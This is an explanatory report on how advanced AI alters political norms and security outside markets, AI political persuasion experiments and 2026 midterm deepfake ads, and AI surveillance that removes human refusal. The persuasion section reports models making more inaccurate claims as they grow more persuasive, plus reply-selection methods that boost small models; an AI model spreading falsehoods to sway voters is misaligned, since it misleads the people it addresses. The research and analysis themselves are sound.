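# How advanced AI changes political norms and security systems by routes other than the market

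## What political norms and security systems are, and why markets do not govern them

Advanced artificial intelligence affects politics and security partly through the economy, by changing prices, jobs and profits. It also affects them directly. A government that watches its citizens with software needs fewer informers, and an army whose computers propose targets may leave its officers less time to object. These effects would matter even if wages stayed the same. They affect the norms that restrain people in power and the systems states use to protect themselves, both of which societies build slowly and mostly without contracts.

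Most of the AI in question consists of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This definition is close to the one in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The term refers to a model's rank rather than a fixed level of ability, so a model can fall behind the frontier without losing any of its abilities, and it remains just as useful to a police force that already has it.

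### Norms, doctrines and deterrence

A political norm is a shared expectation about how people with power should behave, maintained by approval and blame as well as by law. Disapproval usually keeps people from cutting into a bus queue, for example, even though no law forbids it. Similarly, a candidate who loses an election is expected to concede, and refusing damages the candidate's reputation as long as the norm is strong.

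*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and stresses that a sense of "ought" separates norms from other rules. No norm therefore looks bad to the people who promote it. Slavery, for example, rested on norms, because slaveholders and many others thought it proper. The sense of "ought" also makes a norm detectable when somebody breaks it, since people justify breaches only of rules they recognise. When the United States felt it had to explain why it kept land mines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of an emerging norm against mines.

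A security system consists of the forces, agencies, alliances, laws and doctrines by which a state or group of states protects itself. A block of flats has a small one, made up of locks, a caretaker and an understanding among neighbours about who calls the police. A state's security doctrine is its settled principles for using and threatening force and for protecting itself. In the block of flats, the doctrine might be an agreement to phone the police and never confront a burglar.

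Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing potential attackers that it would fail or do them more harm than good. A steel door deters a burglar who expects to fail, and a camera deters one who expects to get in and then go to prison. Neither deters a burglar who doesn't notice it, so deterrence depends on what the potential attacker believes.

Defensive measures can also backfire by creating a security dilemma, in which one state's defenses make other states less safe and lead them to arm in turn. Similarly, when a driver buys a heavier car for protection, collisions become more dangerous for people in small cars, some of whom then buy heavier cars too. The road ends up no safer, even though none of the drivers was aggressive.

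### How norms rise and fall

Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's life into three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" work to persuade others that some accepted practice is wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. A new norm always competes with older ones in this way, and it usually needs an organisation to promote it and governments to endorse it.

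If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and begins to cascade, though many norms never get that far. States then imitate one another because they are under pressure to conform and want to look legitimate abroad, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage people internalise the norm and stop debating it. Women's suffrage followed this course. By 1930, eighty-two years after the Seneca Falls convention, twenty countries had given women the vote, all under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some with no domestic campaign.

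The three stages explain a norm's rise better than its fall, and scholars disagree about how norms end. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, argue that states sometimes abolish a norm outright, and that precise norms are more vulnerable than vague ones when circumstances change, because vague norms can adapt. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think "death" is the wrong word. They argue that a norm is part of a larger structure of rules, which helps it survive long periods of disobedience, and that states modify or replace it, or the activity it governed disappears. The dispute matters for AI because a government can weaken a norm in practice while still professing it, and this would not show up in a count of formal repeals.

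### Why prices leave these effects out

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of its price. When a neighbour hires a loud band for a party, the band's fee does not account for the sleep the rest of the street loses.

In a hypothetical sale, a company licenses a powerful model to a customer, and together they gain 10 million dollars. The sale also creates a 1 per cent chance that someone steals the model and does 5 billion dollars of damage to third parties, which is an expected loss of 50 million. Counting everyone affected, the sale loses 40 million dollars on average, but the company and the customer still sign because they both gain.

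A law that made the seller pay for the damage could fix this if the seller had enough money to pay. Facing an expected bill of 50 million dollars against a gain of at most 10 million, the seller would turn the customer away. But a company with only 500 million dollars' worth of assets would go bankrupt before it paid out 5 billion. Its expected bill is then 1 per cent of 500 million, or 5 million, and the sale is profitable again. The outsiders also cannot easily pay the company to refuse the sale. If they are 50 million people who each stand to lose a dollar on average, none of them has much reason to organise the payment.

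Someone could add up the losses from a stolen model or a wrecked network, but not the losses from damage to a norm. If a police force buys AI to replace officers who might have refused an unlawful order, the public loses a protection that nobody owned, and nobody can sue over the loss.

Markets also fail to price security because it is a public good. One person's use of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude those who do not pay. Street lighting is the usual example. Each household would gladly let its neighbours pay for the lamps, so voluntary payments fund too few of them, and towns raise taxes instead. Restraint among states is also a public good. A government that forgoes a useful weapon bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with everyone, and no world authority exists to tax the others.

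Ordinary commerce has upset security before. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to fix a ship's longitude. Its makers built it for commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach countries that had no part in the sale and had until then been safe from them.

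### Four routes other than the market

AI can change norms and security systems in at least four ways that do not depend on prices. It makes some acts easier, removes the need for other people's cooperation, and pressures rivals to copy each other, and its early uses set precedents.

Lower costs matter because expense accounts for much of the restraint that people credit to principle. A government that must pay someone to listen to each telephone call will listen to few of them, even if its constitution lets it listen to them all. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, notes in *AI Governance* that even mundane AI could cut the cost of surveillance and repression. How far it does so is still partly an empirical question. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, put a related question on its in-house institute's research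 agenda: whether AI makes surveillance cheaper, more effective or both. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also warned that AI could make it politically easier to go to war.

The need for cooperation is a separate restraint, and money does not always buy cooperation. Orders pass through people, who can refuse them, delay them or tell a newspaper. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Dafoe mentions the straight boulevards of Paris, which planners built in large part to suppress riots, because cavalry could move along them quickly. The boulevards made repression easier, but the cavalry still had to be willing to ride. A machine that does the riders' work removes the need for their cooperation, even if it costs more than the cavalry did.

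Dafoe's theory centres on pressure to copy. Once one group adopts something that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Historians of technology used to say that a technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. Dafoe agrees, but adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Farming may have spread this way even though, on Dafoe's reading of the evidence, it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

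Rivals can arrive at a result that none of them wanted. Suppose two states each value mutual restraint at 3 and mutual adoption of some weapon at 1. Adopting alone is worth 4, and being the only one without the weapon is worth 0. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by adopting the weapon instead of 3. If its rival adopts, it gets 1 by adopting instead of 0. Each state therefore adopts the weapon regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

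Many sociologists and historians reject this way of talking. They point out that the development of a technology, seen up close, is full of dead ends and human choices, and that the bicycle could have looked different. Some add that calling a technology inevitable excuses those who build it and discourages everyone else from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that both sides can be right at different scales. Individuals do choose, but over decades competition weeds out many of the groups that chose against the functional option. That seems fair, but it makes the theory a weaker guide to any particular decision. It also leaves room for agreements, because the calculation above changes once a group no longer gains by adopting a technology alone.

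Precedent shapes a norm early on, when few states have taken a position and each state's conduct has a large influence. If a state uses a new kind of weapon, other governments learn what they may do from the reaction, whether that is silence from the state's allies or outrage. One state's use is enough to set the precedent, and no sale is required.

### Submarines and nuclear weapons

One test of these mechanisms is the twentieth-century rule that submarines must spare merchant crews. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 held submarines to the same law as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was close by. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan reaffirmed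 the rule in the *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* and invited all other powers to join.

A submarine that obeyed the rule lost most of its usefulness. It had to surface, where a single deck gun could sink it, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to rescue. Attacking without warning was far easier. Germany did so in the Second World War, and its enemies followed. A British Admiralty order of May 1940 called for sinking all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rule but, in view of what the British and Americans had done, did not base his sentence on those violations.

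Scholars of norm death and their critics disagree about whether this norm died. Percy and Sandholtz say it did not, and the 1936 text is still formally in force, with 53 parties. The rule's formal survival did nothing for merchant sailors in 1942, but anyone who later wants to hold a navy to account can still invoke it.

The submarine's design did not determine all of this, since navies with similar boats, bound by the same rule, behaved differently for a time. *Which norms matter?* (Legro 1997) compared submarine warfare with the bombing of cities and the use of poison gas in the same war. States broke the submarine rule, which was among their clearest, but the European powers did not use gas on the battlefield. Legro attributes the difference to military organisations' own ideas of how to fight. Germany's navy had planned around submarine raids on trade, whereas the British navy thought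 in terms of battle fleets and was slower to adopt such raids.

Nuclear weapons changed military doctrine faster than any rule did. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of the American military had so far been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted in an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point). Competition pushed rivals to acquire the bomb, as Dafoe's theory would predict, but it did not push them to use it, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

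Part of the reason is fear. Once both superpowers could retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability), neither could gain by striking first, and the numbers in the calculation above no longer applied. Fear of retaliation explains less about wars against countries without the bomb. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, and neither used its nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. This suggests that a norm also restrained them, though both governments had other reasons to hold back. Luck also played a part. Pruet and colleagues, who see the early Cold War as perhaps the closest parallel to the present, describe harrowing close calls. Eight decades without use is strong evidence that a norm can coexist with a tempting technology, but weaker evidence that the norm caused the restraint.

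AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons because it is harder to observe. Everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, and in 1949 American and British aircraft carrying paper filters picked up debris from the first Soviet test. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that no such instrument is likely to reveal a rival's decisive advance in AI. Governments need to know what a state did before they can approve or condemn it. They can hardly condemn a state for letting software choose its targets, for example, if they cannot tell whether a person or a program chose them.

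### What customers, insurers and investors can do

Markets can also make AI safer, because many buyers want safe AI and will pay for it. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be relatively cautious customers. It is less hopeful about consumers, who often cannot judge a product's risks and do not bear all of them, and about AI that companies use internally, where outsiders see little. It recommends stronger disclosure rules so that investors and customers can act on what they learn, clear liability for harm, support for an insurance market, and government purchasing that rewards secure products. Companies also hold back voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release after the model had found large numbers of unknown software flaws. No law required Anthropic to do this, and CNAS observes that safeguards in general remain up to each firm.

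Private rule-making has a respectable record on technical matters. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman cite the American railways, which standardised time zones and signalling among themselves, and the private body that regulates thousands of stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. They propose that governments license competing private verifiers to test AI systems, an approach that Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promotes. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer that submitted to such testing had taken reasonable care.

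Even on this favourable account, the market depends on the state. Insurers cannot price the risk of AI until the law settles who is liable. Voluntary standards bind only the firms that adopt them, and less careful competitors can undercut those firms. Anthropic observes that AI capabilities can advance in months, while insurers and regulators take years to respond.

A deeper limit is that customers define safety by their own interests. A bank wants a model that does not leak its records, and an interior ministry wants a surveillance system that does not break down or fall into foreign hands. Both will pay for reliability, but a more reliable surveillance system may be worse for the people under surveillance. Customer demand protects outsiders only where their interests match the customer's, and on political norms they often do not.

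There is a stronger case that markets govern the pace at which AI spreads. CNAS argues that because private firms lead the development of AI, commercial incentives will do much to shape how it spreads. *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, argues that AI needs vast infrastructure and investment and achieves little until people fit it into working institutions. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. Electricity took decades to spread, and those who see AI as a normal technology expect it to follow a similar course.

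Slow adoption of AI would delay the effects that need many users, such as a general fall in the cost of surveillance. It gives less protection against effects that a single organisation can cause. A security service can buy a system that most of the economy has no use for, and one army can set a precedent. Governments may also feel pressure to copy one another even without a working system. RAND's commentary, which is sceptical of many claims about AI, accepts that governments are already betting on it to improve their position against one another, and suggests that belief in AI's power may have a greater effect than the technology itself.

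## Persuading voters: what conversations with AI do to opinion and political action

Researchers studying AI persuasion have looked most closely at written conversations. Someone, such as a political party, a lobby group or a foreign government, instructs a language model which position to defend and how. The model then replies to each message a voter writes. Voters seldom see the instructions. The company that built the model also has some influence, because its training affects which positions the model will argue for.

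Canvassers do similar work on doorsteps, but a campaign can hire only so many of them, while it can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. The effect on an election depends on how much each conversation influences a voter, how much of that influence lasts, and how many voters take part. Large experiments have measured the first two, but researchers know much less about how many voters would take part.

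### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments that later work builds on. In them, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no such conversation.

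In two tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation with a model moved people's opinions 41 and 52 per cent further than a 200-word message by the same model. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used a much smaller sample and found that neither interaction nor tailoring made messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The UK experiments also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. One was post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from general text, to shape its answers.

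| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much compute in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual listener | 0.4 |

Personalising arguments to the individual, which many people had worried about most, added the least to persuasiveness, and never more than a point. The later version of GPT-4o was probably no larger than the earlier one, but its persuasiveness rose by more than twice as much as the researchers would expect from a tenfold increase in compute. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent.

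Almost anyone could use the software that picks replies. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. So a company that stops its own model from campaigning does little to stop a group that can train a smaller one.

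### Persuasion by volume

In the UK experiments, telling a model to use facts persuaded people more than telling it to use storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values or any other approach tested. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is because the model then made more checkable claims. Opinions shifted about 0.3 points further for each extra claim.

In a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by comparing AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it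 would have written in their place, but the models still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than the debaters did.

The gap with the coached debaters closed only when the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed. A debater typically took a minute and a half to write about 50 words, while a model produced almost 300 words at once. Under these limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is good evidence that speed and length give AI its advantage, but weaker evidence that facts do, because a shorter message has less of everything else too.

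Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that using facts is always the best way to persuade. They tested newer models with the UK experiments' instructions to use facts. The instructions made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, the best way to persuade probably does differ from model to model. They also found that conversations in which the model urged some concrete action, such as calling a state representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion, while those that cited more sources and numbers were not. These last two findings are only correlations.

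Software that the researchers had checked against professional fact-checkers rated 81 per cent of the claims in the UK experiments accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When told to use facts, the later version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

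The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A campaign that chooses whatever persuades best could therefore spread falsehoods without asking for them or benefiting from them. Its listeners probably wouldn't notice, since in the experiments with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the other side had lied.

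### Comparisons with advertising and tests in real elections

The useful comparison for AI persuasion is with the methods campaigns already use. Chen and colleagues tested seven frontier models on 19,145 Americans and compared some of the models with 30-to-60-second videos in which a human advocate made the case. On whether people in the country illegally should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, the video raised the share of participants in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with the models raised it by 20.3. The models also did better on the minimum wage, although the figure for that video came from an earlier study and needed statistical adjustment.

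A typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the model, so some of the advantage of conversation may come from the extra time it takes. That part of the advantage would matter to a campaign only if voters spent as much time with a chatbot as the participants did.

Opinions of candidates are harder to move than opinions on policy, at least when the candidates are famous. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) reported experiments around three national elections in which AI models argued for one of the top two candidates. In the United States, they recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him,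 according to Science in Poland. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from video advertisements. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and nobody yet knows whether the results would carry over to a real campaign.

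### How long the effect lasts

Much of the change wears off. In the 2025 UK experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained among participants questioned again a month later. In the experiments with debaters, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

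The lasting effect is small, but it suggests that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Its small size also suggests that a campaign would do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, or to repeat them, though researchers have not yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### From opinion to action

Improving a voter's opinion of a candidate doesn't necessarily win their vote. Someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will probably still vote for the opponent, and someone who goes from 85 to 95 was going to vote for the candidate anyway. Only people near the middle are likely to switch sides, and they still have to turn out.

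Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured action directly in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

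The set-ups that changed opinions more did not reliably win more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, neither reliably different from zero. With so few conditions, the tests could have missed a moderate correlation, but other results support the finding. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

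Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. This suggests that AI may be more useful to campaigns for getting supporters to act than for converting opponents. But signing an online petition straight after a conversation is much easier than voting weeks later, and the experiments did not measure turnout. In a separate test, a model got people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional fundraisers got people to give an extra 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either.

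### Why reach is the bottleneck

Suppose a conversation shifts opinion by 10 points, 40 per cent of the shift lasts until election day, and a campaign gets 5 per cent of the electorate to have such a conversation. Average opinion then moves by 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points. If only 14 per cent of the shift lasts, the share of the models' effect that remained after five to ten months, average opinion moves by 0.07 points. If the other side reaches as many people with an equally good model, the effects roughly cancel out.

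An effect of this size could still decide a very close election. To make it much larger, a campaign would need to reach more people, because persuasiveness has less room to grow. The most persuasive set-up in the 2025 experiments would have moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, only 1.7 times the average. Reaching 50 per cent of the electorate instead of 5 per cent would multiply the effect by ten.

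Reaching half the electorate would be very hard, though. The experiments paid people to take part, and few voters are likely to spend ten minutes arguing about tax policy with a campaign's chatbot without pay. They may also resent being asked. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in the US and the UK imagined that a campaign had contacted them. They thought less of a campaign both for trying to persuade them and for using AI. A state that controls what its citizens read and monitors what they write has less trouble reaching them, but a campaign in a free election needs people who are willing to talk to it.

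Many people already go to AI with their own questions. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1 per cent considered AI their most credible source. Campaigns have begun to respond. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a tool that tracks the information people get from AI models about candidates and suggests ways to influence it. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs a conservative centre that studies the same question.

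These everyday conversations could solve the problem of reaching voters, but they would give power mainly to AI companies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The most visible use of AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026 was in video advertisements. Campaigns and outside groups spent an estimated $187 million promoting ads made with AI, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). One reason for the growth is lower production costs. *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (IBTimes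 UK, 2026) reports a campaign ad maker's estimate that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

The total includes ads that used AI in very different ways. In Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the project's researchers describe some ads with lifelike fakes of well-known politicians and others that used AI only to add a crowd or improve a picture.

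The most troubling ads show opponents saying things they never said. In Georgia, the campaign of Republican congressman Mike Collins released a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appeared to say that he had "only seen a farm on Instagram". Ossoff never said this, as CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* reports. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed his opponent, James Talarico, delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

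The Collins video carried a small label saying that AI had made it. By 11 October, the Wesleyan researchers had identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI, but only 27 per cent carried a disclaimer, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). No federal law requires a disclaimer. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, but some of these do not require one either.

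These figures measure how much campaigns used AI, not whether it changed any votes. More than 90 per cent of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost, including Paxton. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists from both parties said they thought the ads had little effect. But the defeats are weak evidence that the ads failed, since the candidates might have lost by more without them, and the strategists had no measurements to support their opinion.

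Research on ordinary advertising gives a better idea of what to expect. For years the Wesleyan researchers have compared where campaigns buy ads with how counties vote. After the 2024 election, one of them said they "tend to find very small effects" (Kashef 2024, *Post-Election Conference Probed Impact of Political Ads, Messaging*). AI-made ads may well have similarly small effects. The experiments on conversations cannot settle the matter, because a voter watching a video cannot ask questions or request more evidence. Settling it would take a trial that randomly assigned which voters saw an AI-made ad.

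### Candour, shared facts and open argument

Even if AI moves few votes, it can weaken the norms that elections depend on. One such norm is honesty about whether voters are dealing with a person and whether a recording is real. This concern is older than AI. In 1912 Congress tried to outlaw fake photographs after a conman turned up with a doctored picture of himself shaking President Taft's hand, according to WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025).

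The events of 2026 suggest that people still recognise this norm but disagree about what it requires. The chair of the Georgia Republican Party defended the Ossoff video as "clearly labeled" satire. Such a defence is a sign that a norm exists, as were the American explanations for keeping land mines in South Korea. Some candidates went further than any law required. Ossoff promised not to use AI in his campaign, and Talarico ended his ads with the line "Made by humans, not A.I." In one poll, 78 per cent of registered voters favoured a ban on AI content that makes deceptive claims about candidates.

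However, campaigns have a reason to hide their use of AI, because voters may think less of a campaign that admits it than of rivals that stay silent. A law requiring every campaign to disclose its use would remove that advantage. But it would not do much to protect voters from being persuaded, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The better argument for labels is that people are entitled to know who or what is addressing them.

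Campaigns also need shared facts to argue about. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, warns that voters may recognise a fake video and still absorb its false claim. Candidates may also have to spend their time on denials instead of explaining their plans, he says in UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026). Instructing models to be truthful does not fully solve the problem. Commenting on the experiments by Lin and colleagues, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai noted that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies" even under such instructions, because their knowledge varies by subject.

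Another expectation is that opponents can answer an argument. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes a democratic ideal in which people weigh the evidence for several views and the better argument wins. When a campaign runs a misleading television ad, its opponents can see it and respond. But in a private conversation, a model can make dozens of claims in 15 minutes without opponents hearing any of them. If a campaign held a million such conversations, its opponents might never learn what it had told people.

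Human campaigners also mislead people, so AI would not necessarily mislead them more. In the experiments with debaters, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and poorly funded candidates compete with richer rivals.

### Helping people deliberate

AI can also help people discuss politics without pushing them towards either side. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to reword messages during divisive online conversations. Users could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. When one person had the assistant, the other thought the conversation was better, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's position on policy changed.

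Other projects use AI to inform voters. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes prompts that help people compare candidates. Older voting-advice websites need someone to prepare all the material beforehand, whereas a model with web search can answer unexpected questions in whatever detail and language the voter prefers. But it may also invent facts or favour one side, and the toolkit uses careful instructions to limit this. The persuasion experiments give some reason for caution, since models in them made false claims even when their instructions stressed facts and evidence.

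A chatbot that argues may also do some good. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked with a chatbot that took on a party identity and a position on an issue the participant had raised. Sometimes it played a member of their own party who agreed with them, and in other conditions it departed from that pattern. The main result was that people became less polarised when the chatbot did not fit their expectations of a partisan. The researchers also asked participants whether they would talk with members of the group the chatbot had represented, though it is easier to say yes on a questionnaire than to start such a conversation.

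## Ruling with fewer people: surveillance, automated enforcement and the loss of refusal

A government needs people to carry out its decisions. Inspectors collect taxes, clerks keep records, and police officers and soldiers use force. Dictators depend on these people too, and a ruler who expects them to refuse or leak an order may never give it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that autocracies can be only so repressive while they need people to carry out their orders, because people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. AI that did this work would remove that constraint.

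Refusal is an unreliable check. Many brutal governments have found enough willing helpers, and people who are free to refuse a bad order can also choose to join a coup. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025). But refusal can still work after courts and parliaments have given in, since a ruler cannot easily replace a whole army or civil service at once.

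To repress its critics, a government has to find them, decide which ones to act against, and act. AI could take over each of these tasks separately, and so far it has progressed furthest in finding critics.

### The cost of reading everything

The law has often relied on the expense of surveillance to protect privacy. For example, a government could not afford to listen to everyone's telephone calls. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record all conversations on street corners without violating the Constitution. Sorting through so many recordings used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe them and piece together the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

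AI could reduce the labor cost of surveillance. As a rough illustration, suppose a million people each write 750 words of messages a day. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute would need three minutes per person, so reading one day's messages would take 50,000 hours. That would require 6,250 analysts working eight hours each and, at $40 an hour, cost $2 million.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and 750 words come to about 1,000 tokens. The million people therefore produce a billion tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, a model could read them all for $1,000, which is 2,000 times cheaper than the analysts. Prices vary, but a model that charged ten times as much would still cost only $10,000.

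The number of analysts may matter more than their pay. A government would have to recruit and vet 6,250 people and keep them quiet, and any of them might decide that reading their neighbours' messages was wrong. A small team of engineers could run the model instead.

A model can read at low cost and still flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning something the government wants to stop. The model flags 99 per cent of them, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The government gets a list of 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. If checking each name takes an officer a day, the list requires about 10,000 days of police work, so the state still needs a lot of staff.

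However, this protects people only if the government cares about mistakes. A government that wants to frighten its critics can punish everyone on the list, or take away their passports automatically. Amodei suggests that a powerful enough AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government on some issue, including people who never made their disagreement explicit in words or actions. These people would find it hard to prove the AI wrong, because there would be no statement to dispute.

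### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some of the best evidence on whether AI surveillance works comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local governments bought. They searched almost three million government contracts and identified 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

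They first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. But something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the spending. They therefore also looked at unrest they could trace to the weather, since rain or thunder can affect whether people gather but local governments don't control it. Using this unrest gave a larger estimate of the effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

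Testing whether the AI reduced unrest was harder because police buy more of it where they have had trouble. A simple comparison of places could therefore make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that usually brings unrest and found that it brought less in places that had already bought more AI. An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by at least half. Cameras without AI did not effectively suppress unrest. This fits the calculation about messages, because a camera produces more video than officers can watch.

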